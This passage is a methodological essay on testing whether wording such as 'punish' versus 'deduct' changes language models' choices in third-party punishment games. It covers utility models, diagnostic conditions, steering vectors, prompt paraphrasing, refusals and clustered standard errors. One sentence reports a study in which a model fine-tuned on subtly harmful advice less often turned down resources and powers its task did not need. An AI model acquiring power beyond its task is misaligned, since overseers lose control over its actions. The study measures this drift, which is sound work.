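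The sums run over the other players. α measures how much the player dislikes having less than others, and β how much the player dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. If β were 1 or more, someone richer than everyone else would be willing to give all their money away.

In Fehr and Fischbacher's game, if the divider keeps everything and the observer spends *s* points, the divider, recipient and observer end with 100 − 3*s*, 0 and 50 − *s*. While the divider is still ahead of the observer, the observer's utility is

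*U* = (50 − *s*) − (α/2)(50 − 2*s*) − (β/2)(50 − *s*).

Each point spent costs the observer 1, cuts the divider's lead over the observer by 2, and cuts the observer's lead over the recipient by 1. Utility therefore changes by −1 + α + β/2 per point, and the observer punishes if

α + β/2 > 1.

The label does not appear in this condition, so no change of label can alter the choice.

The formula also predicts how much the observer spends. An observer who meets the condition spends 25 points, because that leaves the divider and observer with equal amounts and spending more would only lower the observer's utility. Any other observer spends nothing. The condition is the same for any transfer *m* below 50, but the predicted spending falls to (50 − *m*)/2. If 60% of observers met the condition, average spending would rise by 0.30 points per point of shortfall, close to the 0.28 that Fehr and Fischbacher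 measured.

That match is less impressive than it looks. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts people's two inequality-aversion parameters at about 0.42 and 0.49. Whichever is α, α + β/2 is about 0.7, so an observer with average parameters would not punish. Either many observers are far more averse to inequality than average, or something besides inequality aversion makes people punish.

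The same arithmetic rules out inequality aversion as an explanation for some published model results. In *Outraged AI*, DeepSeek-V3 acted as an observer with 10 points and, roughly nine times in ten, spent 9 of them to punish a 16–14 split. This left the observer with 1 point, the divider with 0 and the recipient with 14. The observer had trailed the two players by a combined 10 points before punishing, and it trailed the recipient alone by 13 afterwards. No permitted values of α and β make that change worth 9 points.

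### What a moral judgment adds

People's choices depend on more than payoffs even when the labels stay the same. Capraro, Halpern and Perc describe an experiment by John List in which participants with $10 could give up to $5 to someone who had $5. About 70% gave something, and many gave $2.50. When List added an option to take $1 from the other person, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice. Only 20% took the dollar. Participants could still have given $2.50, so a preference over earnings alone can't explain the change.

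Wording effects are just as hard to explain with such a preference. Assuming that people avoid the worst case or minimise regret instead of maximising utility doesn't help, because those rules also depend only on payoffs. Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility has to depend on how an action is described, and *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) takes the same position.

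Steven Levitt and John List offer a simple way to do this. They add a moral term to the utility of money, which depends on the harm to others, the norms that apply and whether anyone is watching. Their version assumes that what one person gains another loses. That fails for costly punishment, where both lose, but Capraro and colleagues point out that letting the moral term depend separately on other people's payoffs solves the problem. For the observer, the result can be written as

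*U* = outcome utility + γ × *M*(act, words),

where *M* is how right the act seems as worded and γ is how many points the observer would give up for one more unit of rightness. An observer who can spend 10 points or nothing on a divider who kept everything then punishes if

10(α + β/2 − 1) + γ[*M*(punishing) − *M*(doing nothing)] > 0.

For an observer with the invented values α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and γ = 3, the outcome part is −2 under every wording, because the payoffs don't change. If "deduct points" seems exactly as right as doing nothing, the total stays at −2 and the observer keeps the money. If "punish" seems one unit more right than doing nothing, the total rises to +1 and the observer pays. If "punish" seems one unit less right, the total falls to −5.

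A moral term can fit any result if the researcher chooses its value after seeing that result, so it needs to be measured separately. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked people how socially appropriate each option was and paid them for matching the most common answer. A tester could ask a model for similar ratings in separate runs, use them to predict which labels will raise punishment, and only then look at the choices. A failed prediction would count against the moral judgment explanation, but a successful one wouldn't confirm it, because a learned association could be shifting both the ratings and the choices.

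### Telling a judgment from a guess

A label can change what seems right and also hint at what the experimenter wants. *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) uses a trade-off game in which these two effects are closely tied. One person can either give 13 cents to each of three people, including themselves, or choose an allocation that raises one of the others to 23 cents. Some participants see these options labelled "be fair" and "be unfair", and others see "be ungenerous" and "be generous". Most people judge the equal option right under the first pair of labels and the unequal option right under the second, and they tend to choose accordingly.

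Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara say they use the names to create an experimenter demand effect. They also cite a study in which the names had the same effect whether choices were public or private. This suggests that people had come to see the named option as right and were not just trying to look good. A tester can't repeat that check on a language model, because its answer always goes back to whoever sent the prompt, and promising that nobody will read the answer changes only the prompt.

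People pick words to get what they want, so it can be reasonable to read a label as a hint. In *Playing with words*, Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2022) let recipients choose how to describe a decision to the person making it, who would either keep 50 cents or let the recipient have it. Out of six descriptions, recipients chose "steal" more often than chance. In a follow-up with only two descriptions, 50% of those who chose "steal" expected to get the money, compared with 25% of those who chose "boost". A model trained on human writing could learn that a harsh word often comes from someone who wants a harsh response. Cook and colleagues add that training on human feedback may push models towards answers that look fair or please the user.

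A tester can measure this by keeping the label fixed and varying the stated expectation. Half the prompts would state that the researchers expect most observers to pay, and the other half that they expect most not to. If the punishment rate differs greatly between the two halves, the model responds strongly enough to the prompter's wishes that a label could work in the same way. If the rate hardly changes, this explanation becomes less likely, though a subtle hint might still work where an explicit one does not.

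### Does a label effect rule out a fairness principle?

The argument that it does can be put in four steps.

1. An agent guided by a fairness principle makes the same choice whenever the facts relevant to fairness are the same.
2. The "punish" and "deduct" prompts have the same payoffs, so the facts relevant to fairness are the same.
3. The agent chooses differently under the two prompts.
4. Therefore a fairness principle does not guide its choices.

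Step 2 is the weak one. Fairness depends on payoffs and also on whether the divider earned the money, broke a promise or cheated, and a prompt may omit these facts. The word "punish" implies that someone did wrong, so it can be evidence about what the prompt omits.

For example, an agent might start with a 50% chance that the divider did something wrong. Suppose writers use "punish" in 80% of cases where there was wrongdoing and 20% of cases where there wasn't. After reading the word, the agent should put the chance of wrongdoing at 80%. If its rule is to punish only when wrongdoing is at least 70% likely, it will pay when the option is called "punish" but not when it is called "deduct", even though its standard hasn't changed.

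A tester can repair the argument by stating in the prompt that the 100 points were a windfall, that chance decided who would divide them, that nobody had made a promise, and that a coin toss picked the option's name. The name then carries no information about the divider, so an agent that understands these statements and still responds to the name is not using it as evidence.

Even the repaired argument supports a narrower conclusion than step 4. The agent could be following a fairness principle most of the time and an association the rest. It could also hold that punishing someone is a different act from deducting their points, because punishment expresses blame. That would be a moral judgment and not a fairness principle, though many people seem to make judgments like it. (If any label effect proved that an agent had no concern for fairness at all, Eriksson and colleagues' results would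 prove it of people.)

### Does a stable rate show that there is one?

The opposite argument starts from an agent that punishes selfish dividers at the same rate under every label.

1. If a learned association drove the choice, the rate would change with the label.
2. The rate does not change with the label.
3. So a learned association does not drive the choice, and a fairness principle does.

The problem is step 1, which holds only for associations with the label itself. A model may have been trained on hundreds of descriptions of this game, in which observers pay to punish selfish dividers. It would then associate punishment with the game, which is recognisable whatever the option is called. Teo's finding that labels had no consistent ordering is not evidence against this kind of association.

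*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that behaviour that seems to emerge among models may instead be reproduced from their training data. It responds to an experiment in which models, paired at random and rewarded for picking the same word, settled on shared conventions. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules of that game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew the best move after a success, but fewer predicted how the whole group would end up. The models in the experiment could have been reproducing published results instead of forming conventions, and their behaviour would look the same either way.

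This is a real problem, but the evidence for it has limits. Asking a model whether a game resembles an existing theory prompts it to look for one, which it may not do when simply told to play. The best move in that game is also easy to work out, so a model could answer correctly without relying on memory. Someone testing the punishment game could ask the same question in separate runs. A "yes" would be a warning that the model may have recited its answers, but it wouldn't prove that it did.

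A deeper objection to the argument from memory is that a rule learned from text may itself be a fairness principle. All of a model's dispositions come from its training, and people learn standards of fairness from others too, so the test is how widely the rule applies, not where it came from. A memorised response to "Player A kept 100 points" should weaken when the amounts, the story and the number of people are unfamiliar, while a general standard should still apply. Testing several labels in one familiar game doesn't measure how widely the rule applies.

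### Six diagnostic conditions

Each condition below changes the basic test so that at least two of the explanations predict different results. Nobody appears to have run this set of conditions on a language model in the third-party game.

- *Equal split, harsh label.* The divider gives 50 points, and the option is still called "punish". A matching prompt calls it "remove points".
- *Invented word.* "Spend 10 points to dorvel Player A. Player A loses 30 points." The effect on earnings is the word's only definition. A tester should use several invented words, because any one of them may happen to sound harsh or friendly.
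- *Harmless punishment.* "Spend 10 points to punish Player A. Player A loses nothing." The matching prompt replaces "punish" with an invented word.
- *Disguised story.* A shop's prize draw gives Ana $100 in vouchers to share with Ben however she likes, and she keeps them all. Carla, a stranger with $50 in vouchers, can hand back $10 of hers, and the shop then cancels $30 of Ana's. There are no players, points or punishments in the text.
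- *Both wordings together.* The prompt shows the "punish" and "remove points" versions, states that they lead to the same earnings and that chance decides which one the agent gets, and then asks for a choice under one of them.
- *Graded unfairness and cost.* The transfer runs from 0 to 50 points, and each point spent removes from 1 to 5 points.

| Condition | Outcome preference | Moral judgment | Learned association | Guess about the prompter |
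|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, harsh label | Never pays | Rarely pays, unless "punish" suggests hidden wrongdoing | Pays more under "punish" | Pays more if "punish" reads as a request |
| Invented word | Same rate as with familiar labels | Rate depends on how right the described effect seems | Effect of the label disappears, but a memorised game may still trigger punishment | Fewer hints, so less effect |
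| Harmless punishment | Never pays | May pay to express disapproval | Pays more under "punish" | Pays more if "punish" reads as a request |
| Disguised story | Same rate | Same rate if the moral facts are the same | Rate changes if the game or its vocabulary was the trigger | Rate changes if the story suggests a different wish |
| Both wordings together | No label effect | Effect shrinks if the label served as evidence | Effect may persist | Effect shrinks if the model tries to look consistent |
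| Graded unfairness and cost | Changes at points the formula predicts | Responds to both, with words shifting the level | May ignore the price, or jump at any inequality | No firm prediction |

The equal split is the simplest of these. All three people have 50 points, so any spending makes the observer poorer and creates inequality. Under the formula, each point spent changes utility by −1 − α/2 − β, which is always negative. Since the division gives the agent no reason to spend points, an agent that does so more often under "punish" than under "remove points" is responding to the word.

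Punishment that does not harm its target is harder to interpret, because people might also choose it. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara compared the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses an offer loses it, but the proposer keeps their share and never learns of the refusal. Refusing lowers the responder's earnings and increases inequality. People still demanded an average of 3.1 cents out of 10, compared with 4.0 in the ultimatum game, and 32% demanded an equal split. An agent that pays to punish a selfish divider who loses nothing could therefore be protesting, as some people do. If it pays just as often when the divider has shared equally, protest is no longer a plausible explanation.

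Showing a model both wordings together gives clear evidence only if the label effect persists. Cook and colleagues describe a proposal by George Gui and Olivier Toubia to tell models about the different versions of an experiment, so that they don't fill in missing details differently in each. A label effect that survives this treatment can't easily come from the model treating the word as evidence about those details. But if the effect disappears, the model may only have inferred that the tester wants consistent answers. The test would also reveal little about what the model does when it sees only one wording, as it would in ordinary use.

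Graded conditions allow a much more exact test. Suppose each point spent on punishment removes *r* points from a divider who kept everything. An inequality-averse observer punishes when α(*r* − 1)/2 + β/2 > 1. At *r* = 1 the observer never punishes, because β is below 1. As *r* rises, the observer should switch from never punishing to always punishing, at the same *r* under every label.

How punishment should change with the size of the unfairness depends on whether the observer can choose how much to spend. An observer who can spend any amount should punish just as often when the divider gives 40 points as when the divider gives nothing, but spend 5 points instead of 25. If the only option is to spend 10 points and remove 30, the condition for punishing is still α + β/2 > 1 for transfers up to 30, but becomes α > 2 at 40. A jump in the punishment rate just below an equal split is therefore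 no sign of a memorised rule when the agent can choose how much to spend. Such a jump is more suspicious when the penalty is fixed and large, as it was for the models in *Outraged AI* that punished nearly every unequal split.

### A disguised sharing game

Cook and colleagues' Federal Reserve working paper is the closest published example of disguising a fairness game, though it studies sharing rather than punishment. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot, and if B refuses, A keeps everything, so A has no financial reason to offer anything. The researchers tested ten open models, from Mistral 7B to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Most offered close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing.

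The offers changed a lot with the model's position in the prompt. The table gives average offers calculated from the published regressions, leaving out pot size, which made little difference.

| Model | Advises Player A | Plays Player A | Divides the pot with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
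| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Cook and colleagues attribute these differences to perspective, such as the switch from third person to first, but the prompts differed in other ways too. Only the advisor was told that Player A wanted as many points as possible, which could by itself explain the offers near zero. In the first-person prompt, the pot "must be divided between us", so the user was the recipient. If the models were trying to please the user, they should have offered more in this version than to an anonymous Player B. Maverick did, but both Mistral Small models offered much less, which is evidence against the general explanation that models offer what they guess the prompter wants.

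The researchers disguised the game as a business decision with the same payoffs. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position, and if the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. In another, a landlord can offer a tenant a rent cut. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. OLMo 2 and Microsoft's Phi 4 had offered about half in the plain game. In one landlord version, OLMo 2 offered 22% and Phi 4 offered 16%, and in the other, both offered 6%.

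Not every model moved towards self-interest. Phi 4 still offered about half in one story about exchanging yen with a friend or acquaintance. Gemma 3 raised its offer from nothing in the plain game to about 13% in the landlord stories.

The models' fairness may have depended on the game's vocabulary. Cook and colleagues suggest something similar, since the models' written reasoning referred less to academic research when the game was disguised. In one explanation from the undisguised game, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That finding comes from the ultimatum game, where the proposer gets nothing if the offer is refused. Here Player A lost nothing from a refusal, so the model seems to have recalled a result that didn't apply.

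But the disguises also changed who had a claim to the money. In the plain game, two people divide a pot that neither earned. The trader already owns the currency, and the landlord is owed the rent. Someone who firmly believes in sharing windfalls equally could refuse the buyer a discount without contradicting that belief. Many people do take ownership into account. In an experiment that Capraro and colleagues review, participants produced the money before dividing it, and about 60% followed a standard under which those who contribute more may deserve more. One of the landlord prompts also asked what the landlord *would* offer, which calls for a prediction instead of a choice.

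A disguised punishment test has to avoid this mistake. The voucher story keeps the windfall, gives Ana full discretion and leaves Carla a stranger to both. Before using such a story, a tester could ask people to rate how unfairly Ana and Player A behaved. If the ratings differ, the story has changed the moral facts and needs rewriting.

Sharing results also can't substitute for punishment results. Cook and colleagues fitted an inequality-aversion model to the choices of nine language models and found stronger aversion than in people. They swap Fehr and Schmidt's α and β. In the original notation, where α is the dislike of having less than others and β the dislike of having more, α + β/2 is between about 2.5 and 3.6 for all nine. All nine should therefore punish in the 100/0/50 game, even Maverick, which shared almost nothing in two of the three positions. This prediction is weakly supported,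 because the estimates of α come from a game where the language models almost never offered more than half. It would be easy to test, though, and if the language models didn't punish, that would show that the fitted preference doesn't extend beyond sharing.

People's behaviour gives a reason to doubt that it would. In a large study by Jonathan Chapman's team, also covered in the review, eight measures of social behaviour fell into three almost unrelated groups: altruism, punishment and inequality aversion.

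### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the computations that produce a choice. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* does this for decisions about sharing money in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers gave the model two prompts that differed in one word, describing it as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave away 49% of the money when described as generous, 22% when described as selfish, and 46% when the prompt used neither word.

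They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts called features, to find which features differed between the two prompts. They kept only those that differed in the same direction in eight other pairs of prompts, which varied the amounts and the wording (for example, "prosocial" and "egoistic"). Some of these features promoted words such as "split" and "equal", while others promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal".

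With the "generous" prompt in place, the researchers set the group of features most active on reasoning tasks to the values they had under the "selfish" prompt, and average giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to a random group of the same size lowered it by 0.6 points.

The researchers also combined the differences into a single adjustment, called a steering vector, and applied it in games they hadn't used to build it. In the trust game, where a player invests money with a partner who may return some of it, average investment rose from 16% to 43% with the vector and fell to 3% with its reverse. Steering towards generosity also raised the lowest offer that ultimatum responders would accept, an effect closer to punishment. A responder who had only become kinder might accept lower offers, so the vector seems to represent something more like a standard of equal division.

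The vector could also encode a habit of answering "half" whenever a prompt mentions dividing money. As a control, the researchers applied it to three numerical puzzles, and the answers barely changed. But none of the puzzles involved sharing, so this result can't rule out the habit. The researchers also selected features that behaved consistently across wordings, so they were bound to find some. This doesn't show whether those features outweigh the model's other responses to wording, and the paper acknowledges that they may explain only part of the model's choices.

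Cook and colleagues found a similar transfer with a simpler method. They computed a vector from the difference in internal activity between prompts describing a "fair and equitable" agent and prompts describing a "rationally optimizing" one, all set in the currency story. They then applied the vector to the plain dictator game, where it moved offers towards half in one direction and towards zero in the other. At extreme strengths it even made Gemma 3 share. So something these models use in the disguised game also affects the plain one, although their unsteered choices in the two games can differ greatly.

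Neither study applied its vector to an observer who could punish. If the vector represents a fairness standard, applying it should increase punishment of a divider who keeps everything and leave equal splits unpunished, whether the option is called "punish" or "remove points".

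## Running the test and analysing the results

Testers need to run many differently worded prompts to measure a label's effect, because every prompt has quirks that raise or lower the punishment rate. Running one prompt a thousand times gives a very precise rate for that prompt but almost no information about the rate for a paraphrase.

### The procedure

1. *Fix the payoffs.* Use the same rule in every prompt for what punishing costs and removes, including the limit on what the divider can lose. Fix the model's dated version, the temperature and the reasoning setting too.
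2. *Write matched prompts that differ in one element.* The easiest way is to write one text with a blank wherever the label occurs, and fill the blanks with "punish" or "deduct".
3. *Check that the model can state the payoffs.* In separate runs, ask what everyone ends up with if the divider gives 20 of the 100 points and the observer spends 10 to remove 30. The right answer is 50 for the divider, 20 for the recipient and 40 for the observer. Do this under each label, because a model that makes more mistakes under one of them may punish differently for that reason alone.
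4. *Cross the label with role, persona, unfairness and cost*, so that each label appears with every combination of the others.
5. *Write many paraphrases for each label.* Ten is a reasonable start.
6. *Randomise the order of the options.* For each paraphrase, list paying first in half of the runs and second in the other half.
7. *Record refusals and unparsed answers separately* from decisions not to punish.
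8. *Fix the analysis before the main run.* Write down the main comparison, the number of paraphrases, the rule for refusals, and the largest gap that will still count as "no effect".

Whether the model reasons before answering can change the result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether it would turn down resources and powers that its task didn't require. When the model reasoned first, it gave the acceptable answer about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave that answer 30 percentage points less often. A punishment rate therefore applies only to the reasoning setting it was measured under, and testers should run both settings if they can.

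Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that changing one element of a prompt also changes how a model fills in details the prompt leaves out, even when the rest of the wording is identical. Both versions of the prompt should therefore state the facts that a label might otherwise imply, such as how the divider got the money.

The written plan guards against trying many prompts and reporting only the most striking result, which is unusually tempting with language models because another prompt is so easy to try. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, point out that researchers choose a model, persona, framing and temperature, and often don't disclose those choices. Someone who tries six pairs of prompts and publishes the pair with the largest gap will usually overstate the effect. Including pilot data in the final result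 carries the same risk. Kaplan picked two of seven traits because they had moved most in a preliminary run, and then wrote new questions for them. For one of the two, the drop was about 18 points in the preliminary run but 12 on the new questions. A tester should likewise write new paraphrases after the pilot.

### Crossing the factors

Here is one workable design.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
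| Label | "punish", "deduct" |
| Role | judge, observer |
| Persona | none, a thrifty person |
| Unfairness | the divider gives 0, 20 or 50 points |
| Cost | 5 or 15 points to remove 30 |

This makes 48 combinations. With 10 paraphrases of each combination and 10 samples of each paraphrase, the whole test takes 4,800 runs. Each run is used in several comparisons. The label comparison and the comparison of judge with observer each have 2,400 runs per side. The equal split and the two prices also provide some of the diagnostic conditions described earlier.

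The main reason to cross factors instead of changing them one at a time is that they can interact. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, showed this with a task unrelated to fairness. They gave GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied five prompt features: whether letters or symbols named the sets, the order of those names, the order of the sets, whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set, and whether it asked for an explanation. Each feature had two versions, giving 2⁵ = 32 prompts for each trio of sets.

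The researchers had drawn the sets at random, so an unbiased model would pick the option listed first half of the time. GPT-4 picked it 63% of the time. It also picked the set called B over the set called C 74% of the time. Using symbols instead of letters weakened the preference for a particular name, but the model then picked the option listed first 73% of the time, up from 54% with letters. Testing only the names would have shown the improvement and missed the stronger order bias. The worst combination was also the most ordinary way to ask the question, and in it GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time.

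Telling the models that the order and letters were random did not stop them favouring an option by its position. GPT-4 still chose the first option in 64% of cases, and Meta's Llama 3.1 switched to favouring the second. A sentence saying that a coin toss picked the punishment option's name may be just as ineffective, so a tester should include it in only some prompts and compare the answers with and without it.

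Averaging did work. When Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across all 32 prompts, each model chose the two sets almost exactly equally often. They advise researchers to average over a balanced set of prompts instead of looking for a neutral one. In a punishment test, this is good advice for option order and for letters such as "A" and "B", but averaging over the label or the role would hide the effect the tester wants to measure.

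### Writing the paraphrases

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) counts prompt variants as versions of one question only if they have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. A variant that asks for an explanation before the choice is therefore a separate condition.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should write the variants. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, wrote theirs by hand because they doubted that model-written ones would be neutral. Kaplan had Llama 3.3 70B write six versions of each question from a checklist, and someone reviewed each version before use. The second method takes much less work, and the review seems to address most of the concern about neutrality. In a punishment test, the paraphrasing model should receive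 the text with the label left blank. Otherwise it may add words like "offence" to the "punish" versions only.

Einwiller and colleagues applied their method, LLM-ABS ("LLM agent behavior study"), to the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. They gave eight models 10 neutral prompts, 10 times each, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition. They then changed the amount, the unit or the system prompt (the standing instruction that a company or developer places before the user's text), trying eight versions of each.

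Most models divided the money equally most of the time. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little, while long ones written for commercial chatbots made several models more generous. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split under every change. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied a lot, and gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Researchers running a punishment test should therefore report the full system prompt, even if it doesn't mention the game.

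A punishment test can avoid two gaps in this design. The researchers changed one factor at a time, so they could not tell whether a system prompt mattered more for some amounts than for others. They also pooled the 10 prompts with the 10 repeats, so their results show how much the answers varied but not how much of that variation came from wording.

### Refusals and unparsed answers

Einwiller and colleagues filtered out refusals and invalid answers, and Brucks and Toubia removed the 5% of cases in which GPT-4 failed to complete the task. Excluding such cases could distort the comparison between labels in a punishment test, because a model trained to avoid harm could refuse to "punish" someone but still "deduct" points.

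In an invented example, a tester runs each label 400 times. The model refuses 60 times under "punish" and punishes in 265 of the other 340 runs, or 78%. It refuses 4 times under "deduct" and punishes in 246 of the other 396, or 62%. The gap is 16 points when refusals are left out. It would be only 4 points if the model would otherwise have chosen not to punish in every run it refused under "punish", and to punish in every run it refused under "deduct". Under the opposite assumption, it would be 20 points. The tester should report that range and the number of refusals under each label.

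Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, published the counts needed for this calculation. They gave 82 models from 11 families two versions of an imaginary life-or-death vote, running each version 20 times per model. Everyone who chose A survived, while those who chose B died if too few others chose it. One version stressed that choosing A kept you alive, and the other that everyone would survive if most people chose B.

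| Text | Chose A | Chose B | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing one's own survival | 1,472 | 70 | 98 |
| Stressing everyone's survival | 346 | 1,128 | 166 |

The share choosing B rose by 64.5 points, from 4.3% to 68.8%. Whatever the unusable answers would have been, the rise would be between 58.5 and 74.6 points, so they can't explain it. Unusable answers matter more in the results for individual model families. The Claude models gave no usable answer in 70 of 280 runs with the first text and 80 of 280 with the second. All their usable answers were A with the first text and B with the second. Their share choosing B with the second text is therefore 71% if the total includes unusable answers and 100% if it doesn't.

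However, each framing had only one text, so the study can't show how much of the gap could have come from rewording the same idea. The texts also differ in the information they give. Only one explicitly states that people who choose A will survive, and only one specifies what happens when exactly half choose B. Rewording alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the emphasis on the group may not have caused it either.

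A tester needs rules for sorting answers before seeing any. "I would rather keep my points" is a decision not to punish, while "I can't take part in a game about punishing people" is a refusal. Answers that the program can't read form a third category, and cases where a reasoning model runs out of space before answering form a fourth. Recording any of the last three as zero punishment creates the problem that affected Teo's data. Wang and Zhang first looked for an exact "A" or "B", then searched the text for a pattern, and passed only the remaining answers to another model. Their method is safer than having each model interpret its own answers, as Einwiller and colleagues did, because a weak model may also interpret answers poorly. The label should be hidden from whatever sorts the answers.

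Asking again after a failure is reasonable, but the first attempts still need to be counted. Kaplan asked up to three times when a model ran out of space, and reported unanswered questions separately from the main rate.

### A model of the choice

Because the choice is yes or no, a logistic model suits it. The model adds up influences on the log-odds of punishing, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the agent pays:

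log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*U* + β₂*C* + β₃*L* + β₄*R* + β₅*A* + β₆*LU* + β₇*LC* + β₈*LR* + β₉*LA* + *w*ⱼ

- *U* is the unfairness, in tens of points by which the transfer falls short of 50. It runs from 0 to 5.
- *C* is 1 at the higher cost and 0 at the lower.
- *L* is 1 for "punish" and 0 for "deduct".
- *R* is 1 for a judge and 0 for an observer.
- *A* is 1 with the persona and 0 without.
- *w*ⱼ is the random effect of paraphrase *j*, the amount by which that paraphrase raises or lowers punishment.

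Products such as *LU* are interaction terms, which let the label's effect depend on the other factors. A tester can add others, such as the product of role and unfairness.

Models of this kind are called generalised linear mixed models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use them to analyse AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. Messing explains why prompt variants get a random effect while language models and temperatures don't. A tester picks a language model to learn about that model, but uses particular paraphrases only to represent all the others they could have written. By the same reasoning, the label is a fixed term.

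The label term β₃ is the effect of the word "punish" when all other variables are zero, which in this coding means an observer with no persona, facing a cheap punishment and an equal split. A positive β₃ means that the word alone makes the agent pay more often to punish someone who has shared fairly. If a researcher first subtracts the average from *U*, β₃ instead measures the effect at average unfairness.

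The interaction β₆ measures whether the word changes how strongly the agent responds to unfairness. The next table gives three invented results for "punish", all with the same punishment rate when the divider keeps everything.

| | Equal split | Divider keeps all | Label term | Interaction over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "deduct" | 5% | 62% | – | – |
| "punish", case A | 10% | 78% | +0.78 | 0 |
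| "punish", case B | 5% | 78% | 0 | +0.78 |
| "punish", case C | 21% | 78% | +1.62 | −0.84 |

In case B, the word changes only how often selfish dividers are punished. In case C, both punishment rates rise by 16 points, so the gap between the two dividers stays at 57 points. The regression still gives a negative interaction, because a move from 5% to 21% is a bigger change in log-odds than a move from 62% to 78%. Case A has no interaction in log-odds, although the gap grows from 57 to 68 points. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether there is an interaction, depending on the scale they use. They should state the scale in their analysis plan and report the punishment rates as well as the coefficients.

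In the earlier results, some agents punished in 0% or 100% of runs. The log-odds are infinite at those rates, so ordinary software returns enormous, meaningless coefficients. A tester can use a version of the statistical model that limits extreme estimates, or just report the rates. Other agents, such as DeepSeek-V3, went from almost never punishing to almost always punishing as soon as a split was slightly unequal. A single slope for *U* would miss that jump, so it is better to give each transfer its own term.

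### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester writes 10 paraphrases of the prompt using "punish" and 10 different ones using "deduct", and runs each 40 times with a divider who keeps everything. The agent punishes in 78% of runs under "punish" and 62% under "deduct". Within each label, the punishment rates of the 10 paraphrases have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

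If the 800 answers were independent, the standard error of the 16-point difference would be

√(0.78 × 0.22/400 + 0.62 × 0.38/400) = 0.032, or 3.2 points,

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 22 points. But the 40 answers to one paraphrase share its quirks. The tester really has 10 measurements per label, and the standard error is

12 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 5.4 points.

The interval now runs from about 5 to 27 points, with a slightly larger multiplier because there are only 10 values on each side. The effect is still clear, but its size is much less certain. With 3 paraphrases per label and the same spread, the standard error would be 12 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 9.8 points, and the interval would run from about −11 to 43 points. The 16-point gap would then be compatible with no effect or with an effect in the opposite direction.

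This correction has been standard advice since *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends it for benchmark questions that share a passage. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, makes the same correction by resampling whole groups of related answers. It also adjusts for the number of comparisons, which matters when four labels give a tester six pairs to compare. In the worked example, the naive standard error is 41% too small. Messing found naive standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two real applications, where the choice of grading model added further uncertainty.

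More samples of the same paraphrases would help only a little. Part of the 12-point spread is sampling noise, because 40 answers give only a rough estimate of each paraphrase's rate. Taking that noise out leaves a true spread of about 10 points. For *P* paraphrases per label and *S* samples of each, the standard error is roughly

√[(2/*P*) × (95 + 1,940/*S*)],

where 95 is the variance between paraphrases and 1,940 the variance of single answers to one paraphrase, both in squared percentage points. Each row below uses 400 runs per label.

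| Paraphrases per label | Samples of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 40 | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 20 | 4.4 points |
| 40 | 10 | 3.8 points |

Even an unlimited number of samples from the original 10 paraphrases would bring the error down only to 4.4 points, which 20 paraphrases achieve with no extra runs. (Reading the probability of each answer directly, as Montero-Porras and colleagues did, is equivalent to unlimited sampling, but it leaves the differences between paraphrases untouched.)

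*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same thing on real results, by scoring a small mathematics model on repeated draws of 100 school problems. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were 10 variants each of 10 templates. A naive 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

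Corrections calculated from the sample also become unreliable when there are few groups. Resampling whole templates raised the coverage to 97% with 50 templates but only to 85% with 10. A tester with three paraphrases per label should therefore distrust even the corrected interval. With one prompt per label, the data contain no variation between paraphrases, so Qiu's solution is to estimate it from an earlier or separate set of results.

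### Claiming that a label has no effect

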